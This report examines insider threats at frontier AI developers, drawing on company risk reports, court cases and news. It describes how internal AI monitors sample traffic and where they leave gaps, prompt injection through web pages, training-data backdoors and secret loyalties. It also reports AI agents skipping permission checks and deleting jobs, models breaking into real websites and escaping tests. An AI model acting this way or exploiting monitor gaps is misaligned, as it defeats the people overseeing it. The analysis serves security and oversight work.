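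Whistleblower law protects some behavior that a monitoring system would treat as suspicious. An employee gathering evidence for a regulator may, like a thief, open files she rarely uses and copy them. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Code lists not retaliating against them as a sign of a healthy risk culture. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This group probably includes evaluators like Vera, who have some of the most dangerous access.

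SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, according to BillTrack50's summary. Complete logs of staff activity could remove that anonymity, because a security team that can see what every employee types can work out who filed a report. A developer that monitors its staff closely would need to keep the channel outside its ordinary logs, for instance by having an outside firm run it and letting employees report from their own devices.

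## What developers report about their own controls

Until Illinois's audits begin, most of the public evidence about how AI companies guard against their own staff comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has published three long accounts: a May 2025 report on how it put ASL-3 into practice, and the Risk Reports of February and August 2026. They describe substantial protection for model weights. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that tens of thousands of contractors had used its models for eleven months without the filters against biological weapons.

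A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so an admission is strong evidence that the failure happened, but weaker evidence of how serious it was. A company's claim that a control works is also weaker evidence unless outsiders can test it. A report of no incidents of a particular kind proves very little, because the company may have missed them or chosen not to publish them.

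### The ASL-3 report of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model the company protected under ASL-3. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. The report lists several security measures already in place.

The controls Anthropic reported include the procedure in its October 2024 plan for temporary access to model weights. A second person must approve the access. Anthropic said this makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights, which is a modest and believable claim. It did not claim that the procedure stops two employees who collude, or explain who chooses the second person.

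By May 2025, Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected that "over time" they would make it very difficult to copy a model without detection.

To guard against tampering, Anthropic required extra reviews of some code changes, cryptographic signatures on every change, and a designated team responsible for each critical part of the code. These rules applied to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. Vera, the hypothetical engineer, would hide her backdoor in training data, which the rules as described may not cover.

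In 2025, Claude helped review routine code changes at Anthropic. By August 2026, the company was using Claude Opus 4.8 to review changes, and the blogger thezvi (2026) infers in *Anthropic Risk Report* that people no longer do most of this work. A model can read every line, which no colleague has time to do. But an engineer with access to the same model could privately test a malicious change against it and revise the change until the model no longer flagged it.

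In 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, close to the bottom of the 5–10% range it had estimated. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the initial design, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. It acknowledged that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" but did not describe any of them. Insiders are the people most likely to know about these exceptions, which could include an old laptop that runs unapproved software or a team that can open the weights without a second approval.

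### Who can use a model without the filters

Some legitimate users need answers that the biological-weapons classifiers would block. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could exempt organizations with which it had an established relationship from certain classifiers, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. It continued to monitor exempt organizations and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists "manual vetting" of exempt users among the company's main protections against known biological and chemical weapons.

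This procedure was for customers, and Anthropic did not describe how its own employees obtained exemptions. In August 2026 it emerged that one way was a software flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the classifiers' blocking and their record of what they had flagged. Traffic with this flag was exempted automatically, and the exemption was broader than the one an outside laboratory could get only by passing a check and accepting monitoring.

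The February report also has a section on Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals". Anthropic placed it among the alignment assessments in the chapter on sabotage, which is about AI acting autonomously. Even if the assessment finds that such a model has no harmful goals of its own, a person like Vera might still be able to misuse it.

Later models made access control more important. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and is for general release, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. The two therefore differ in the software around the model, and a single wrong setting could give someone the less guarded version.

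An honest exempt user can also be a danger if someone hijacks the user's AI agent. An attacker could hide instructions on a web page that the agent reads and have it work on a weapon without the filters. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get significant help with a biological weapon this way. It argues that criminals already have a strong financial motive to hijack agents for free computing, which is easier, and that nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale. This is reasonable evidence that large-scale hijacking is difficult, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who needs only one exempt agent and is willing to spend months hijacking it.

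### The human-feedback contractors

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk with models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Outside vendors supply many of Anthropic's workers for this task. These workers count as insiders under CISA's definition because they have authorized access to the company's systems.

Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025, when the company first deployed the classifiers, and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes this to the August Risk Report, which gives about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* and thezvi give the same figures. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers.

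This happened because the contractors' traffic also carried the internal-use flag, which disabled both the classifiers' blocking and the logging of their results. A result that would have raised an alarm therefore "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in Anthropic's words. The transcripts were kept, but nobody had a reason to search them. The models had presumably still learned in training to refuse dangerous requests, so that layer of protection remained.

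Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors. It later wrote that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 threat actors are presumably the individuals and small groups with limited resources that Anthropic worries about in connection with known weapons. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have found work at one of the vendors, and that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough.

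In May 2025, Anthropic excluded its most trusted staff from the threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard because there were few of them. That same month, it began giving models with only some of their safeguards to a group of insiders that grew to about 50,000. Many more insiders could therefore misuse a model than could copy its weights.

Anthropic looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had written during the period. The Next Web gives the results:

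| Source of transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |
| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations were potentially "dual-use", meaning useful for both good and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Its experts had advised in 2025 that a model contributes to such weapons mainly by helping repeatedly over a long time.

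The conclusion may well be right, since very few people want to build a biological weapon and most who do would not think of applying to a data-labelling firm. But the review was weakest where a malicious insider would be hardest to recognize. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information, so their exercises would have been a good place to hide a real attempt. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. Even someone who read one of those transcripts might have taken it for an ordinary test. The same problem applies to the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, which include the kind of work Vera does.

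The shortness of the conversations is also weaker evidence than it seems. The figures imply an average of about 2,700 exchanges per person, so a contractor could have spread a project over many short conversations. Similarly, Anthropic wants to keep customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days because the steps of developing a weapon may look harmless one at a time. The review could have missed such a sequence if it judged each transcript separately. thezvi argues that someone stuck on one step might need only one conversation.

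The gap ended in April 2026. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised its assessment of the risk known weapons posed in February from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. The other problem was how vendors screen their workers, and The Next Web does not mention any new standard for that.

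The February report shows why a favourable self-assessment is weak evidence. Anthropic had published a long analysis of its safeguards, including the filters and the vetting of exempt users, while 50,000 people were using its models through platforms covered by neither. There is no sign that the company hid this. It had overlooked the platforms, so readers of its analysis had no way to know about them.

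### A borrowed key

A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. According to The Next Web, some of the vendors' workers exploited a weakness in the system to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. This route to the models was open for several weeks in total.

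Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. It reported that they had not reached any weights, customer data or core networks. According to thezvi, it also reviewed the logs of what they had done with the models and considered the risk low.

Anthropic's 90-minute response deserves some credit, but the company learned of the problem from an outside tip. The response time shows how well it reacts to a warning, but it is unclear how long the contractors would have kept their access without one. The protections around the weights made no difference because the contractors wanted to use the model and didn't need to copy it.

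### What Anthropic's internal monitors read

Anthropic has AI systems that read some of its staff's exchanges with models after the fact. The August report gives the share they read, which varies greatly by type of traffic. The table's last column assumes that the systems pick each request independently at random.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read | Chance of reading at least one of 100 requests |
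|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools | All | 100% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 99% |
| Potentially impactful actions through common coding tools | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% at most |

After the first stage reads a request, a second stage removes false alarms, and researchers then examine about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, in two of Anthropic's tests the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the real problems.

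Anthropic built the monitors to catch misbehaving models. They check for violations of the user's intent, sabotage of the assigned task and attempts to escape observation. They also check for anything that weakens the company's security, so they might flag an employee's instruction to an agent to disable a safeguard. They are less likely to detect Vera, whose model would be doing exactly what she asked. The monitor that fully covers the common agent tools checks the model's answers but not the employee's questions, and Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring. Anthropic still logs most of the excluded traffic, so an investigator who already suspected Vera could probably read her conversations.

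The monitors also have gaps that a person could exploit. They cover most but not all internal users. Anthropic also disclosed that there are simple ways to switch them off, which it described only in the unredacted report. Withholding these details is a sensible precaution against AI models, which might learn about the weaknesses from published text. It protects less well against insiders, since at least 200 employees can read the full version.

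Such a gap can arise without malice. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. Investigators would have lacked the same record if the employee had asked for the deletions.

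The company found out because of the deletions. Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but it admitted in the August report that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive machines. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use, and that it was building controls to keep employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. Controls designed to prevent accidents may do little to stop an engineer who knows how they work.

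Routine monitoring missed the borrowed key, the unmonitored agents, and three cases in which Claude models broke into real websites during security tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered those three cases in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. An insider who deleted nothing and told nobody might have stayed undetected for longer. Anthropic has reported no deliberate sabotage by an employee, but given these misses, that is only slight evidence that none has happened.

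### Weight security in August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic still protected its weights at ASL-3, with sophisticated insiders out of scope. It had excluded them in May 2025 and kept the exclusion when it completely rewrote the policy. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand such insiders and the most capable state attackers. Its account of its own weakness is credible, but it cannot inspect its competitors' defences.

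The report lists ten security controls. Several, such as two-party approval and limits on outgoing data, also appeared in the 2025 account. Others include hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These last two would hinder an intruder with a stolen login more than an engineer at her own desk.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not say which six. If each control were equally likely to have one, there would be a 60% chance that two-party approval, the main defence against a lone insider, has a limitation that the public cannot see. That limitation might be trivial, or it might exempt a whole class of accounts. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the caveats, because a thief could use them, but without them outsiders cannot tell how well two-party approval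 works.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than its defences. Its efforts against misuse may also make stealing the model weights more attractive to people who can no longer get unguarded answers through an ordinary account.

Anthropic also has more to lose than before. In August, it disclosed Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release, so its staff have access to abilities that no customer can buy. It introduced the model first in a few parts of the company with better controls. thezvi considers ASL-3 inadequate for such a model and writes that its theft would be extremely bad.

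### Disclosures by other developers

OpenAI has published less about how often its internal controls fail than about the controls themselves. The Next Web claims more broadly that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. This is a journalist's judgement, and such a negative is hard to prove.

The best-known failures at other developers in 2026 involved models that got out of control. One article in The Next Web mentions two OpenAI models that escaped their tests, and another, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. These cases show that a company's test environments can fail to contain a model, but they are little evidence of what its contractors or engineers can do with an unfiltered one.

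OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have not reported a similar case, but this does not show that they control their contractors better. Anthropic had not reported one either until it found its own, and it said it published partly so that other developers might check for the same gap. Ranking developers by how many failures they admit would also favor those that looked least carefully or published least.

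### Redactions and outside reviewers

In its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that might directly help people misuse a model, or that might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The first reason fits the details of insider controls well. The second gives Anthropic considerable discretion, since the company decides how much the public would benefit. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the appendix's title.

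Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August report's draft chapter on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The review shows that at least one significant incident is missing from the public text, but it was not an independent audit, because Anthropic's own model wrote it.

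Outside review has covered only part of the subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research. METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions, which is much better access than the public has. But the review concerned how far models could speed up research, so it could not have been expected to uncover the contractors' missing filters, which belonged to the section on weapons.

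Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some authority over the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so for the August report. The RSP requires an independent review only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund describe "highly capable" as a very high bar.

When US Representative Casar (2026) asked Anthropic about the break-ins during its security tests, the company assured him that its normal safeguards would have prevented them. He replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. An assurance about employees would be even harder to check, because those logs would also contain employees' private conversations and confidential work.

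The most useful outside evidence on internal controls is a test in which a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but none was as severe as those the company already knew about. An insider who had read Anthropic's list of known weaknesses would therefore have started with more severe weaknesses to exploit than any the tester found.

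## Recorded cases of theft, tampering and hijacked access

Court records and news reports provide a partial check on AI companies' own accounts because they describe some incidents that the companies did not choose to publish. The sample is small, and a jury has weighed the evidence in only one of the cases below. Several others rely on the account of one company or an unnamed source.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centre designs

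Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains large AI models. On 21 May 2022, he began uploading this information to a personal account and continued for almost a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Early accounts mentioned more than 500 files. Prosecutors later raised the number to more than 1,000, and at trial they presented more than 2,000 pages.

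The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* explains that Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers. Ding copied text from source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The Justice Department said this got the material past Google's system, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. The limits on outgoing data that developers use to protect model weights would probably not have stopped him either, because two thousand pages of text fit easily into one gigabyte, RAND's example of a monthly quota.

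Google caught Ding because of a public appearance. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that he resigned on 26 December 2023, and that three days later Google learned he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Google reviewed its camera footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. It then searched his network activity history and found the uploads, about 19 months after they began. Google had the necessary records during that time but did not recognize what they showed. Anthropic's planned central record of development work could fail in the same way if the AI that searches it looks for the wrong signs.

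Ding had worked at Google for about three years when he started taking files, so a check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. His interest in Chinese start-ups seems to have developed alongside the thefts. He was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one company by around June 2022, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. In a document quoted by Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

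In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets.

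On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient and mentioned the need to deter others. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

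Anthropic excludes state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard, but the espionage ruling in Ding's case shows how hard they can be to identify. Prosecutors with search warrants and an 11-day trial could not prove a link to the Chinese government to the judge's satisfaction. A company's security team would know much less during a theft, so it could hardly tell whether the standard covered the thief.

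No framework provision fits Ding's theft well. Google DeepMind published its first framework about a year after his last upload, and the security measures in its current version protect model weights. Anthropic's 2023 promise to restrict knowledge of training techniques to employees who needed it comes closer, but it did not mention the design of chips or data centres.

### Xuechen Li and xAI's code

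According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, he was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers and worked on components across its entire technology stack. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, having renamed and compressed them first, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. On the same day, he received the last payment from selling about $7 million of xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on his last day he signed a statement that he had returned all company material.

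xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect data theft. That took 17 days, compared with 19 months at Google, but Li had already left and the files were outside the company. xAI says that he admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. It also says that he had changed the password of the most important account on the day xAI confronted him, and later claimed to have forgotten it.

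xAI reported that it ran background checks, trained its staff in security and monitored for data theft, which are much the same measures that OpenAI lists under "Insider threats" in its governance framework. If xAI's account is accurate, these measures detected the theft without preventing it. A check for money problems would not have singled out an engineer with millions in cash. A rule that blocked uploads from work laptops to personal storage might have stopped him. Anthropic's published limits on outgoing data apply to the computing environments that hold its weights, so they would not necessarily cover an engineer's laptop.

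If Li had worked at Anthropic, his access would also have put him outside the threats its ASL-3 Security Standard covers, because an engineer who helps train the main model and works on every part of the system can almost certainly reach machines that process the model's weights.

The courts have not established that Li stole anything. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) rests on a preliminary assessment of the evidence. It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. His lawyer was concerned that parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself in a potential criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused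 X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Such an order can temporarily keep stolen files from a rival, but the engineer will still remember how the system works.

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees and enticed two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, to steal code (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) denied the allegations. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

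The judge dismissed the amended version of xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets. xAI had pointed to OpenAI's questions about his past projects. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains that the judge considered these questions a routine part of hiring and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable for asking any candidate about earlier work.

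If xAI had proved its claim, Li would be an example of a compromised insider, recruited by a competitor. Prosecutors similarly failed to show that Ding had knowingly served a government. In both cases the evidence against the employee was much stronger than the evidence against the outside party that supposedly benefited. That may be because both men acted for themselves, or because recruitment leaves few traces.

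It is unclear what Li allegedly took. xAI accused him of trying to take its "entire code base" to OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Breaks Ground in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) called the case the first lawsuit to allege that an employee stole generative AI code. xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets but does not mention them in its specific allegations against Li. No one could run Grok, xAI's chatbot, with the code alone, but the code could help a rival train a similar model.

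### Tampering at xAI and ByteDance

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system instructions and found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's code review. xAI did not name the person or explain the motive, so the person may have been a malicious insider, an employee who thought the change was justified, or someone using a hijacked account.

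xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders spot a suspicious edit, provided that the published text is the one in use. The value of the new checks depends on whether they are harder to bypass than the old review, which had already failed once.

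Users noticed both changes because the results were public and strange. A backdoor could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Neither incident came close to the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but the same kind of edit could presumably loosen a model's safety rules. Anthropic's Security Standards, which have the general aim of keeping models intact, are among the provisions that come closest to covering such edits.

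ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has reported a clearer case of sabotage. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of damage involving 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but if it is correct, even an intern had enough access to disrupt a training run. ByteDance was not on METR's list of developers with published safety policies.

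### Hijacked, borrowed and false identities

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to sources cited by The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data was involved. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in or whether an employee's account was used.

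The intrusion happened before OpenAI had a safety framework. Today's measures to protect weights would do little against a similar theft of research ideas, the kind of loss RAND's report on algorithmic insights covers.

An xAI employee published an API key on GitHub that gave access to dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for leaked passwords, warned the employee in early March 2025. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key still worked at the end of April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team. Anyone who found the key could have used the models without stealing their weights, but there is no public evidence of misuse.

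According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its release to selected organizations only. One member had legitimate access through work for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to get in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address.

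Fortune (2026) reports that the group based its guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which came from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. One vendor's security failure made it easier to exploit another vendor's access. Anthropic's contract with either company could not have prevented this without controls on the model itself, such as a check that each user had permission.

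All three articles rely on Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed person and said it had seen screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence that the group never used it for hacking. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity went further.

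This is probably the borrowed API key incident that Anthropic described in August. In both accounts, people connected with a vendor reached Mythos Preview in April 2026, and both suggest that they had access for about two weeks. If the incidents are the same, the forum's members used a model that lacked its biological classifiers, and some of them had no connection to Anthropic. The most relevant part of the company's policy would then be its promise to maintain access controls for users exempt from its filters. The contractor's worker would count as a malicious insider in CISA's broad sense if they knowingly lent the credentials, even if the group only wanted to try the model.

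No case of a bribed worker at a frontier developer seems to have become public. In a well-documented case from 2024, KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, hired a North Korean IT worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. It held four video interviews, checked references and ran a background check, which found nothing because he was using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 sent him a laptop, noticed malware on it as soon as he started using it, and cut off his access within about half an hour.

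KnowBe4 would have satisfied a rule that required only a background check, such as the one in the EU's Code of Practice. The company was also lucky that the impostor loaded malware straight away, because someone who did the job properly for a year before touching anything sensitive would have been far harder to detect.

### How common insider breaches are

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, publishes an annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* that covers thousands of breaches across many industries. It counts an incident as a breach if an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. In the 2024 edition, insiders were involved in 35% of breaches, but 73% of those were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. About 9% of all breaches therefore involved insiders who did more than make a mistake.

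Stolen credentials are a more common problem. In Verizon's 2025 edition, attackers got in by abusing credentials in 22% of breaches, more than by any other route. The 22% can't be compared directly with the 9%, because it excludes breaches caused by mistakes or insider misuse. But the two figures suggest that a typical company should worry at least as much about someone else using an employee's password as about employees misusing their own access.

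Both figures cover only detected breaches, which probably makes insiders look rarer than they are. An outsider has to break in, which can trigger an alarm, while an engineer who copies files she is allowed to open may appear to be doing her job. Ding had uploaded everything by May 2023, but his thefts could not have appeared in any statistics compiled before the end of that year.

The definition also leaves out much of what matters at an AI company. The changes to Grok's instructions would not count as breaches because they disclosed no data, and Vera's questions to a helpful-only model would not count either. The percentages cannot show how likely a particular developer is to employ a malicious insider, because they are shares of breaches rather than of companies or employees.

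### Which insiders appear in the record

| Case | Kind of insider | How it was discovered | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Malicious; convicted of theft | His public appearance in Beijing | About 19 months |
| Li, xAI | Malicious, according to xAI | Routine log review | 17 days |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Unknown | Users saw strange answers | Hours |
| Intern, ByteDance | Malicious, according to the company | Not public | Not public |
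| OpenAI's internal forum | None confirmed; possibly a hijacked account | Not public | Not public |
| xAI's leaked key | Careless | Outside firm's scan | Still valid almost two months after the first warning |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Contractor's worker whose credentials outsiders used | Probably an outside tip | About two weeks |
| KnowBe4 | Impostor | Malware alert | Almost immediately |

Malicious employees acting for themselves are the best documented type of insider. Some cases involve contractors or careless staff, but there is no proven case of a state or competitor recruiting an employee of a frontier developer. Outsiders discovered several of the incidents or prompted their discovery, which suggests that internal monitoring misses a good deal. Companies may not disclose the cases they catch themselves, however, which could partly explain this pattern.

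No public case shows an insider stealing the closely guarded weights of a frontier model. The nearest examples involve weights that a company had already shared. In March 2023, a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came, or probably came, from people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with the files, which makes them insiders by CISA's definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, which is consistent with these cases if leaking a legitimately received file does not count as theft.

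There is also no public case of an employee or contractor using a developer's model to attempt mass harm. However, models that might give substantial help with biological weapons have existed for only a short time. Anthropic first activated ASL-3, as a precaution, in May 2025. If five developers have each had such models for 18 months, the record covers 7.5 developer-years. Even at an average of 0.4 cases per developer per year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The absence of known cases rules out only a very high rate of misuse, and only if the companies would have detected and disclosed every case.

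## Executives as insiders

Insider programs usually protect a company's leaders from its staff. The leaders decide who gets access, and the security team that reads everyone else's logs reports to them. But a chief executive also has authorized access and can often order staff to change or suspend a safeguard. The EU's Code of Practice counts senior managers among possible insider threats. The concern is that an executive or a small technical group could use a powerful model to seize power, or secretly train it to serve them.

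### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out this concern in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, where they compare AI-enabled coups with ordinary ones. The interview in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with the same comparison. An ordinary coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would need far fewer supporters.

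The report describes three ways this could happen. Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Leaders of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every test and later turn against the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build their power.

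Exclusive access matters because an ability that many people share gives none of them much of an advantage. If several organizations have the same hacking model, defenders can use it to find and fix their weaknesses first. A company whose models speed up its research could pull well ahead of its rivals, and its leaders also decide what its computers work on. Vera can query one helpful-only model, while her chief executive could assign thousands of copies to a private project. Anthropic's staff already have a mild form of exclusive access through the unreleased Model 2.

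Davidson and his co-authors want developers to adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, including misuse by their own leaders, and to audit models for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

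Sharing is the hardest of these proposals to reconcile with the rest of a safety framework, because each additional organization with access to a dangerous model has its own insiders. A developer could limit the problem by sharing the model with a few institutions that can check on the developer and each other, but it would still have to trust more people.

### Hidden loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes a secret loyalty from a simpler backdoor like Vera's, which needs a trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work toward someone's goals in many kinds of situations and adapt its behavior to avoid discovery.

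Suppose the chief executive of Vera's company wants the next model to favor him. He asks two engineers he trusts to add examples to the data for the last stage of training, and tells everyone else that the project is for a confidential customer. One engineer approves the other's change, as the rules require. The logs record the change, but the head of security reports to the chief executive and accepts his explanation. Unlike Vera, who had to get her backdoor past her colleagues, he only needs two engineers to help him and the head of security not to object.

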